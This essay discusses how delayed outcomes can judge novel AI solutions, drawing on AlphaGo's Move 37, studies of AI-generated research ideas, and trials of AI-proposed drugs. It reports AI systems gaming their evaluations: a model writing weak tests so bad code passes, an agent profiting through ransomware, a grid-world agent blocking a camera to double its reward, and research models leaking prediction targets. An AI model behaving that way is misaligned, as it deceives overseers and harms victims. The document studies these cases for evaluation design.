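# Using delayed real-world outcomes to judge novel AI solutions

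## What waiting for the outcome is meant to settle

An AI system sometimes produces a solution that its overseers cannot assess. The solution may score well on every available measure and still make no sense to the best specialists in the field. One response is to use it, or test it on a small scale, and judge it by what happens afterwards. Doctors have long judged treatments this way, and investors judge fund managers the same way. The method is appealing for AI because nobody has to understand the solution first.

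The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players ever. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players often make this shape, but normally closer to the edge of the board. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. He apparently thought the move had been relayed incorrectly, as a contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Google, DeepMind's owner, later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.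 That figure measures how surprising the move was, and it could be just as low for a blunder.

AlphaGo won about three hours later. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

### Why a game of Go could settle so much

Winning was exactly what DeepMind wanted from AlphaGo, and the rules of Go define winning completely. In *MONA*, a paper on a training method that rewards an agent for plans its overseer approves of in advance, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say Move 37 succeeded because "the reward in Go is perfectly specified". The commentators judged moves by a rougher standard than the final result. AlphaGo chose its moves by its estimated probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would prefer a 99% chance of winning by a point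 and a half to an 80% chance of winning by twenty. A commentator who counts territory will mistake some of the resulting moves for errors.

The answer also came the same afternoon. Each player had two hours and then a few one-minute overtime periods, and both were in overtime by the end, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). A loss would have done DeepMind little harm. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and the players began the fifth two days later. That loss was also informative, because it showed that a system's score for its own work is a prediction the result can contradict. AlphaGo still put its chances at about 70% just after the move by Lee that turned the game, and its estimate collapsed only several moves later.

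Anyone can also replay a game of Go, and doing so changes the story of Move 37 somewhat. AlphaGo placed more than a hundred stones in that game, and we can't tell from the win alone which of them earned it. The main developer of KataGo, a more recent Go program, wrote in *what was so great about move 37* that today's stronger programs rate the position as nearly unchanged through the move and the two or three that follow. On this analysis, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about equally good. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a commentary from the University at Buffalo, also says that in analytical terms the move did not win the game, and cites expert opinion that Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, though Lee told the press that he never felt he was leading. But the move was not a mistake either. In AI Sensei's analysis of the position, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol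 (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo preferred to make one other exchange first and then play the same move.

The replays are better evidence of whether the move was decisive than Hassabis's account. By move 137 AlphaGo had placed about seventy stones, and someone looking back from a winning position could find a purpose for many of them. To learn whether one stone was decisive, an analyst has to replace it with a different move and see what happens. The commentators who thought the move was a blunder were wrong, but the game alone can't show that it was decisive.

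### Two readings of a strategy that nobody understands

Outside games, the score is rarely so exact. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer whose reward might be flawed and whose agent earns a high reward with an incomprehensible strategy. The strategy may be a good one that humans never discovered, or it may be a bad one that led to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer matched the designers' intentions. According to the paper, people cannot in general count on telling these two cases apart, or even on noticing that they face the question.

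Waiting for the outcome is another way to try to tell them apart. Suppose an AI system proposes a paint to protect steel bridges from rust. Chemists cannot explain the formula, but it does very well in a laboratory test that uses a camera to detect rust stains after a week of salt spray.

The paint is a *genuine solution* if it achieves what its overseers wanted, which is to keep the steel underneath sound, and not only what they measured. It is an *exploit* if it scores well because of a flaw in the scoring but doesn't achieve what they wanted, for instance because a pigment hides the stains from the camera while the steel corrodes. A *delayed outcome* is a real-world consequence that people can observe only some time after the system produces the solution or someone uses it, such as the thickness of the steel after ten winters. The *lag* is the time between using the solution and being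 able to observe the outcome that matters, here ten years.

Judging the paint requires comparing the steel's condition after ten years with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the solution or with the best alternative to it. Here, that is the rust the same bridge would have gathered under the old paint. The comparison can be misleading because of *confounding*, a difference in outcomes that comes from something other than the solution. For example, the road authority might try the new paint on inland bridges, where the air holds less salt, and compare them with bridges on the coast.

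Such exploits do occur. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a small program and then write the program itself, with a reward for passing the tests. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

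### Questions to put to an outcome

How much a delayed outcome can settle depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the measured outcome equal what people wanted?
2. Is there a counterfactual to compare it with?
3. How long is the lag, and what does it cost?
4. Can the system under judgement influence the measurement or its timing?

Before agreeing to wait for the outcome, people also need to consider whether they could undo the harm if the AI's solution turned out to be bad.

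Waiting does not fix a bad measure. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make a profit by operating a computer. The agent discovers that it can earn money by sending out ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The profit would be real, and a longer wait would only confirm it, so an overseer who checked only the bank balance would mistake the exploit for a genuine solution. Waiting helps only if the later measurement is closer to the goal than the original score was. In many fields, the quantities that are easy to record after a year are no closer to the goal than those that were easy to record on the first day.

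Go is one of the easiest cases for testing a counterfactual, because the players can return the stones to an earlier position. Software is sometimes almost as easy. To find out whether a model that decided loan applications was using the applicant's nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, the same researchers changed the nationality on each application, left everything else alone, and ran the model again. Its performance dropped sharply, so nationality had been driving its decisions. Nobody can rerun a bridge's last ten winters, so the comparison has to come from other bridges. It is far more trustworthy if a coin toss decides which bridges get the new paint, because sheltered and exposed bridges then tend to end up in both groups. When the people in charge choose where to use a solution, they often choose places where it was likely to do well anyway, and the outcome then reflects both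 the solution and the place.

While the overseers wait for a result, they can use the paint and risk putting an exploit on every bridge they paint, or they can hold it back until a trial ends and let the other bridges rust needlessly for ten years if it was genuine. A system that proposed a new formula every month would also have produced 120 of them before the first ten-year result came in, and the overseers would have had to decide what to do about most of the others without any outcomes to go on. Long lags also leave more time for traffic, weather or maintenance budgets to change, which makes the eventual result harder to interpret.

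AlphaGo could not change the rules of Go or how points were counted, but some other systems can interfere with their own evaluation. In a toy grid world in *MONA*, an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it registers a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to park one block in front of the camera so that they could collect the reward twice. This spoiled the measurement and delayed the end of the episode. *MONA* also proves more generally that an agent trained to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas one trained only on its immediate reward does not. A weak system may never find a way to act on this incentive, but every additional step between a solution and its evaluation gives a capable system another chance to interfere.

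A lost game of Go causes no harm that needs repair. In the ransomware example, the victims lose their files or money before any profit appears in the accounts, and the overseer's later discovery does not restore them. Delayed outcomes are a reasonable way to judge a solution when a failure would be small or reversible, or when people can confine the first use to a trial whose failure they can tolerate. Otherwise, the overseers need some other check before use, even an imperfect one.

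### What a good result leaves open

If all the answers are favourable, a good outcome shows that the solution has worked here so far, but not why it worked.

AlphaGo won its fifth game against Lee after what looked like a serious error. At move 58 it played an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says that a move early in that game looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective, and Hassabis spoke at the time of a "bad mistake". DeepMind's official commentary in *Challenge Match*, by the professional player Fan, calls the exchange foolish from the human perspective of seeking the best moves. But it also notes that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances barely changed, and that the dead stones turned out to have some use on the other side of the board. Fan also suggests that Lee's unexpected gain may have given him a sense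 of superiority, and that this may be why he backed away from a fight at move 79 that he would normally have taken on. If so, the poor exchange helped AlphaGo win by affecting Lee's mood, and the win is not a reason to play it again.

The final result fits all of these accounts, so choosing among them requires analyzing the moves. The American Go E-Journal's report *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) notes that the published commentaries on the five games include AlphaGo's own assessments from during play. But AlphaGo is the system being judged, and it was about 70% confident of winning at the turning point of a game it lost. An independent program such as KataGo is better placed to judge the moves, though it may share some of AlphaGo's blind spots.

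A good outcome also does not show that a solution will keep working. *Adversarial policies in Go* presents games in which a strong Go program loses to an opponent that researchers trained specifically to beat it. In one game, the program had a group of stones trapped with no escape after move 189. At move 248 it still predicted that it would win, with 91% confidence, and its opponent captured the group at move 273. According to the commentary, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves to save the group. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents would not have revealed this weakness, presumably because they rarely create such positions.

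## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

A research proposal can convince experts and still fail once someone runs the experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, collected expert opinions on the same ideas before and after they were carried out. In an earlier study, they had asked specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to rate research ideas without knowing who had written them. Other specialists wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, generated the rest. The raters found the AI ideas more novel and exciting than the human ones, and expected them to work better.

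For the follow-up, the same team paid researchers to carry out the ideas. Forty-three finished, 24 of them with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, to reduce bias or catch factual errors, for example, and were meant to be doable within three months. The researchers spent about 103 hours each on average and submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews.

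### Drawing the ideas at random

Si and colleagues let each participant name preferred topics, then assigned them an idea at random from those topics. If participants had chosen their own ideas, the most skilled might have picked the most promising ones, confounding the results. The human ideas serve as the counterfactual, because they show what similar researchers achieved with an expert's idea.

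Groups of 24 and 19 are small enough for chance imbalances, though. The researchers with AI ideas were somewhat more familiar with their topics (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale) but put in fewer hours (94 against 113). The ideas themselves may have led to the shorter hours, if people gave up sooner on methods that weren't working. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea, so they saw no sign that either group had done sloppier work. Participants could adjust datasets, metrics and prompts but not replace the method, and they made about three changes per project. One participant had to drop a dataset named in an AI idea because the dataset did not exist.

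### How far the scores fell

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

An overall score of 4 on this scale means rejection by a major AI conference, so the average project of either kind would not have been accepted.

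The AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on all four scores, and each difference is statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not significant on any score when each idea counts once. It is significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality only if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, which overstates the evidence because each paper received four or five reviews. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. Si and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that they had too little data to confirm it.

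The drops in score gave a clearer answer than the late scores because ideas vary a lot in quality, and a few good ones in one group can shift an average of twenty. Subtracting an idea's early score from its late score cancels whatever stayed constant about that idea. For example, if one idea scores 7 before it is carried out and another scores 3, and each loses a point afterward, their late scores of 6 and 2 are far apart, but both drops are one point.

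Subtracting one score from the other removes noise only if early and late scores move together, and in this study they hardly did, so it can't have removed much. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For excitement among the AI ideas it was −0.32, meaning that ideas rated more exciting at first tended to score slightly lower later, although with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Comparing the drops probably gave a clear result because it adds the AI ideas' early lead to their later deficit. On effectiveness, they started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.66 behind, a total difference of 1.83.

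A swing like that would also appear if carrying out the ideas had removed the AI ideas' early lead and left the two groups about equal. The safest conclusion is that the experts' early preference for the AI ideas did not last after the experiments. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to pick AI research ideas by reading them.

### What the experiments exposed

Before the experiments, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One reviewer called an AI proposal for reducing social bias "pretty hard to predict", but thought it would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. The finished project received an average overall score of 4.0. After the experiments, almost every reviewer discussed the measured results. One such result was that an elaborate AI method for producing empathetic replies did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking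 for empathy.

Reviewers also began to complain about weak baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), odd metrics and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have spotted some of these faults in the proposals, so better early review might have closed part of the gap without waiting for results. But reviewers could learn the measured performance only after the ideas were carried out.

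Compromises made while carrying out the ideas could explain some of the drop, but the gap stayed about the same when Si and colleagues left out six AI ideas with such a compromise. The plans for these six included an evaluation by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, the planned study with native speakers was a major reason for the early excitement, and later reviewers complained that it was missing.

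### An expensive verdict that is still an opinion

Nineteen projects at 112.6 hours and 24 at 93.7 hours come to about 4,390 hours of research. The reviews, at 52.5 minutes each, add nearly 160 hours, bringing the total to about 106 expert hours per idea. This excludes time spent by the earlier raters, the organisers and the people who dropped out. At the study's rates of $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus and $50 per review, the work cost roughly $123,000 plus computing. These rates are low for such work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, value their experts' time at $119 an hour, which would put the same hours at about $540,000. Both totals are for ideas that the team chose partly because they were cheap to test.

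The second set of scores was still expert opinion, but the reviewers had seen real results, so these scores were closer to a real-world outcome than the first set. The reviewers spent less than an hour on each paper, and each experiment was limited to what one researcher could do in the time available. The study did not include independent replication or a count of how many other researchers later used the methods. Several participants developed their projects into paper submissions, but they chose which projects to continue, so the submissions don't provide a fair comparison of the two groups.

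Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method, and the rest had personal reasons. Dropouts can bias a comparison even when people were randomly assigned. If researchers were more likely to leave for personal reasons when their project was failing, the finished projects would make the group with more failures look better than it was. The scores of the 43 finished projects don't show whether this happened.

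### Whether newer models still show the gap

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, and no published study appears to have repeated the randomised comparison with models from 2026. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the reviewing stage of that comparison. Six models, mostly smaller ones and four of them released in 2026, wrote proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 of the proposals alongside 96 papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

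This gap resembles the earlier one, but it may not mean that reviewers foresaw how the AI ideas would turn out. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, whereas the human papers describe ideas that had already been tried and had held up. Some reviewers may also have marked down the AI proposals for their style, since reviewers correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of those proposals. In the 2025 study, a human researcher wrote up every project, which presumably made the origin harder to guess.

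Zhong and colleagues also found that reviewers expected the least success from proposals that matched no human paper, and interpret this as a sign of weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence doesn't establish this, because reviewers who distrust anything unfamiliar, as commentators distrusted AlphaGo's Move 37, would give the same scores. Only carrying out the proposals could show which explanation is right. Judges can also overrate a proposal they have only read. In ten of the 26 pairs in a blind study by Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a judge who saw only the final text preferred an untested rewrite to the version that researchers had carried out, though some of those rewrites may have been better.

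The evidence is more direct where a computer can score the result quickly. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human researchers with a program that writes the code for each idea, runs it and returns a score. Models from late 2025 then proposed ideas in successive rounds, building on the ones that had worked. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student on a Stanford course. In the other task, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

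Models still found exploits when their ideas were tested by running them. Several times during development, they changed the network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team had to lock the evaluation settings and make the final check reveal one token at a time. The team also trained a model directly on the scores its ideas earned. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement.

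Jaffe and Sherburn come closest to an answer for 2026. They had 24 human experts and 20 models work on eight unpublished problems in AI development under the same conditions. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did all the programming, with a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

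But other people had chosen these problems, and the models saw a score after every experiment, so they could drop a bad idea within hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four problems, that drop isn't statistically significant. They also had another model check 540 of the submissions for originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either.

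Models seem to favour combining existing work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas aimed to connect separate strands of research, compared with 12% of the human papers. This tendency isn't necessarily a disadvantage on problems like Jaffe and Sherburn's, where 72% of the experts' submissions also combined published components.

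The best models now match or beat human experts on problems with a quick and accurate score. Whether the gap persists for open-ended proposals is still unknown. The reviewers' low expectations in *IdeaTaste* suggest that it does, at least for smaller models, but the 2025 study is a reason not to put much weight on expectations.

### Predicting the result in advance

A reliable forecast would save most of those 106 hours. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas to predict which of two would do better on a set of benchmarks. The model was right on 64.4% of 45 pairs from natural language processing, while the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%, no better than chance.

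Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs drawn from the executed ideas of the 2025 study, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. It judged 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%) correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always picking whichever side won more often, new ideas or baselines, would also beat random guessing. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

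Newer models can do some of this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real results. The task was probably easier than judging proposals all meant to improve the score, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make it worse.

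All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help people decide which experiments to run first but can't replace the experiments. The underestimation matters most for a rare idea that works far better than anyone expects, because a forecaster may rank it too low for anyone to try.

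## Medicines proposed by AI and tested in trials

Before a company can sell a new medicine, regulators normally require it to show in randomised trials that patients who got the drug did better. They don't accept a forecast instead, however good. A drug proposed by an AI system is therefore tested more strictly than the research ideas in the 2025 study were, with more people and, in the best trials, a clear outcome such as death.

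Three such drugs have gone far enough in trials to compare. The London company BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis pill baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The Salt Lake City company Recursion developed REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target of rentosertib and design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs.

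| | Baricitinib | REC-994 | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | February 2020 | 2015 | February 2021 |
| Most informative trial | 8,156 patients, drug or usual care | 62 patients, two doses or placebo | 71 patients, three doses or placebo |
| Primary endpoint | Death within 28 days | Safety | Safety |
| Effect | 13% fewer deaths | Early trend on brain scans, later gone | Lung capacity up 98 mL at the top dose, down 20 mL on placebo |
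| Decisive result | July 2022 | May 2025 | None so far |
| Lag | 2.5 years | About 10 years | More than 5 years so far |

### From a database to an arthritis pill

BenevolentAI's search started from its knowledge graph, a database that stores drugs, proteins and diseases as points and the known relationships between them as links. In Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021), *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, the company's scientists describe how software read recent papers on coronaviruses and added about 40,000 links. The scientists then queried the graph for the human proteins most involved in infection and mapped how the 556 proteins it returned interact.

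One small cluster on the map concerned endocytosis, the process by which a cell takes in material by folding its membrane around it. The scientists suspected that the virus entered cells this way, so they searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both a protein in that cluster and a protein involved in inflammation. They found 16 and chose baricitinib, ruling out the others mainly because normal doses would probably have been too weak to act on both proteins. The search took 48 hours. Smith and colleagues stress how much of it depended on human judgement, so the "AI's reason" for choosing baricitinib was really the reasoning of a team of experts using a powerful search tool.

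Richardson, Griffin and colleagues published the proposal in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020 as a letter titled *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. Specialists disagreed about it. According to ContagionLive's *Arguing the Case for Clinical Testing of Baricitinib for COVID-19*, rheumatologists in Lombardy, who knew the drug well and were working in Europe's first major outbreak, warned that it might interfere with interferon, part of the body's defence against viruses.

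A plausible computer-generated suggestion could also be wrong. Richardson and colleagues began their letter on baricitinib by noting that molecular modelling had identified a few compounds as likely to be effective against COVID-19, including the HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir. RECOVERY, a large British trial, later found that this combination did not reduce deaths. In February 2020, nobody could have said with confidence which of the two suggestions would work.

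### An effect that shrank as the trials grew

Doctors began giving baricitinib to patients within weeks, and the first reports were very positive. Smith and colleagues cite studies from Spain and Italy that matched treated patients with similar untreated ones and found 40% to 60% fewer deaths among the treated. But matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, so some confounding may remain.

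The first large randomised trial was ACTT-2, which the US government funded. *Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19* (2021) reports that 1,033 hospital patients all received the antiviral remdesivir and were randomly assigned to also receive either baricitinib or a placebo. The median time to recovery was 7 days with baricitinib and 8 without. Within 28 days, 5.1% of patients in the baricitinib group and 7.8% in the placebo group had died, but there were so few deaths that the data were consistent with anything from a 61% reduction in the risk of death to a 9% increase. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of baricitinib on 19 November 2020, nine and a half months after the letter.

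Eli Lilly, which makes baricitinib, funded the next trial, COV-BARRIER. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib for the treatment of hospitalised adults* (Marconi, Ramanan and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The main endpoint was whether patients got worse, meaning that they needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilator, or died. This happened to 27.8% of patients on baricitinib and 30.5% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 62 of 764 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 100 of 761 on placebo, a 38% reduction. Researchers name a trial's main endpoint in advance so that nobody can pick a flattering one after seeing the results. A striking result on another endpoint therefore counts for less when the main one has failed.

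RECOVERY was large enough to measure deaths precisely. In *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 8,156 patients at 159 British hospitals to usual care with or without baricitinib. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which can distort subjective measures such as how ill someone seems but could hardly affect a count of deaths. Within 28 days, 514 of 4,148 patients assigned to baricitinib had died, compared with 546 of 4,008 assigned to usual care alone. After adjustment for a small age difference between the groups, the death rate was 13% lower with baricitinib (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%).

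So baricitinib works, but much less well than it first seemed to. Eight earlier trials of baricitinib and closely related drugs had together suggested a 43% reduction in deaths, but adding RECOVERY lowered the estimate to 20%. Based on the trials' figures, baricitinib prevented one death for every 20 patients treated in COV-BARRIER and about one for every 60 in RECOVERY, although the death rate without the drug was nearly the same in both.

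Abani and colleagues say the difference might be due to chance, but by their own test, the probability of chance producing such a large gap is about 1 in 800. They also suggest that the earlier trials enrolled patients more likely to benefit, and point out that ACTT-2 did not allow dexamethasone, a steroid that also calms inflammation. In RECOVERY, the benefit looked similar with and without steroids, but 95% of the patients were taking them, so the trial had little power to find a difference.

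### A drug can work for the wrong reason

BenevolentAI had predicted that baricitinib would calm the immune system, and that it would keep the virus out of lung cells by blocking AAK1, a protein that helps regulate endocytosis. Doctors already prescribed the drug for arthritis because of the first effect. The predicted effect on the virus was new, and the letter presented it first.

The death counts can't show whether the drug saved lives by reducing lung inflammation or the amount of virus, because either effect could prevent deaths. RECOVERY did not measure the amount of virus, so evidence about how the drug worked has to come from other experiments, and that evidence is mixed.

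According to *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review of such predictions, laboratory experiments confirmed that baricitinib acts on AAK1. Early reports also seemed to support an effect on the virus. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (2020) found that viral load fell rapidly in a small series of patients during treatment. But viral load normally falls as people recover, and the series had no untreated group. In *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?*, Schultz, Vera and Sinclair (2020) described this early work, which used liver organoids (small lab-grown clumps of liver tissue) and four patients, as preparation for placebo-controlled trials.

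Later results were less favourable to the antiviral explanation. *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of treatments, reports that baricitinib reduced the virus's growth in liver organoids but not in two cell lines, one of them from a lung tumour. In infected rhesus monkeys, it reduced inflammation and lung damage but not the amount of virus in the nose, throat or lungs. *TREM2+ and interstitial-like macrophages orchestrate airway inflammation in SARS-CoV-2 infection* found that baricitinib almost entirely stopped inflammatory cells from entering the monkeys' lungs, but only two animals in that experiment received the drug.

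The timing also makes an antiviral effect less likely to have mattered much. Half the patients in RECOVERY had been ill for nine days or more when they joined. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the virus is usually declining by the time severe inflammation sets in, but argue that some patients still carry it for weeks. They also speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect explains why it did no better than dexamethasone in a trial where everyone took remdesivir, since remdesivir would already have been acting against the virus. If so, baricitinib should help less when patients also take remdesivir. There was no sign of this in RECOVERY, although only a fifth of its patients were taking remdesivir.

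Baricitinib most likely works mainly by calming inflammation, and the new part of BenevolentAI's reasoning probably contributed little or nothing. A better test would compare baricitinib with a drug that has the same effect on inflammation but barely binds to AAK1. Ruxolitinib is a candidate because it binds to AAK1 about 270 times more weakly, according to Smith and colleagues' figures. Other teams tested ruxolitinib and a similar drug, tofacitinib, against COVID-19, but their trials were too small to settle the question.

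Those trials also bear on how much credit the AI deserves. Baricitinib, ruxolitinib and tofacitinib all block the same family of inflammatory signals, so doctors might well have tried baricitinib without BenevolentAI's letter. The trials compared patients with and without the drug, so they could not show what difference the AI's proposal made.

Whether the AAK1 reasoning was right matters mainly to people deciding whether to trust the system's next proposal, and much less to someone treating a patient. If it was right, the same search might find drugs against other viruses that enter cells by the same route. The success of baricitinib in COVID-19 is only weak evidence that it would.

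### Surrogate endpoints

Death within 28 days is a quick outcome. In slower diseases, death or disability can take many years to occur, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for longer life. Simulating the outcome also avoids the wait, but a surrogate is at least measured in real patients.

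In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome. Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. The condition is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the true outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, and the treatment must affect the surrogate. If all this holds, then

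$$P(T \mid Z) = \sum_{s} P(T \mid S = s)\, P(S = s \mid Z)$$

The treatment appears only in the last term, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate.

In a made-up example, 10% of heart patients with frequent irregular beats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without them. Without treatment, 80% of patients have frequent irregular beats, and a new drug cuts this to 20%. If Prentice's condition holds, the drug must lower deaths within a year from 8.8% to 5.2%, and this can be calculated without waiting a year.

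Cardiologists reasoned much like this in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra beats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs when a US trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), tested whether they saved lives. The CAST investigators first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to stay on it or switch to a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already had a good result on the surrogate.

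After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs could probably also set off fatal rhythms in a damaged heart, a danger that counting extra beats did not capture. Prentice's condition failed because the treatment affected survival by a route that bypassed the surrogate.

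A surrogate can also make an effective drug look like a failure. This would have happened to baricitinib in COV-BARRIER if doctors had judged it only by whether patients got worse. About 212 patients on the drug and 232 on placebo got worse, including everyone who died. Of these patients, 29% on baricitinib died, compared with 43% on placebo. Prentice's condition would require these two percentages to be equal. RECOVERY found a smaller effect, which suggests that luck widened the gap.

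Checking Prentice's condition requires data on the true outcome, so researchers have to wait for it at least once. Even then, a surrogate that worked for one drug may fail for another with different side effects. Blood pressure, for example, might be a poor surrogate for a pill that lowers it but damages the kidneys. Comparing patients with the same surrogate result also loses some of the protection of randomisation, because those who improved without treatment may have been healthier to begin with than those who needed a drug to reach the same result.

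### Good signs on a scan and a breath test

Chris Gibson, a co-founder of Recursion, and his colleagues identified REC-994 by comparing images of cells. In work published in *Circulation* in 2015, they took human blood-vessel cells and switched off a gene linked to cavernous malformation. They exposed the cells to about 2,100 known compounds, photographed them, and used software to look for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. One of the best, which also reduced lesions in mice, became REC-994. The method did not need a theory of the disease, so the case for the drug was mostly that treated cells resembled normal ones.

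Recursion's SYCAMORE trial compared two doses of the drug with a placebo in patients. The primary endpoint was safety and tolerability, and the secondary endpoints were brain scans and measures of symptoms, according to a company release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency. Recursion's announcement in September 2024 that the trial had met its primary endpoint therefore meant that patients could tolerate the drug, which is much easier to show than that it helps them.

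In February 2025, Recursion (2025) also reported "promising signals" in lesion volume and on a disability scale after 12 months at the 400 mg dose. According to RTTNews' *Recursion Presents Promising Phase 2 Data for REC-994 in CCM*, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on that dose and 28% on placebo. But the SYCAMORE trial had 62 participants, split into three groups of about 20, so a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in seven if the drug did nothing.

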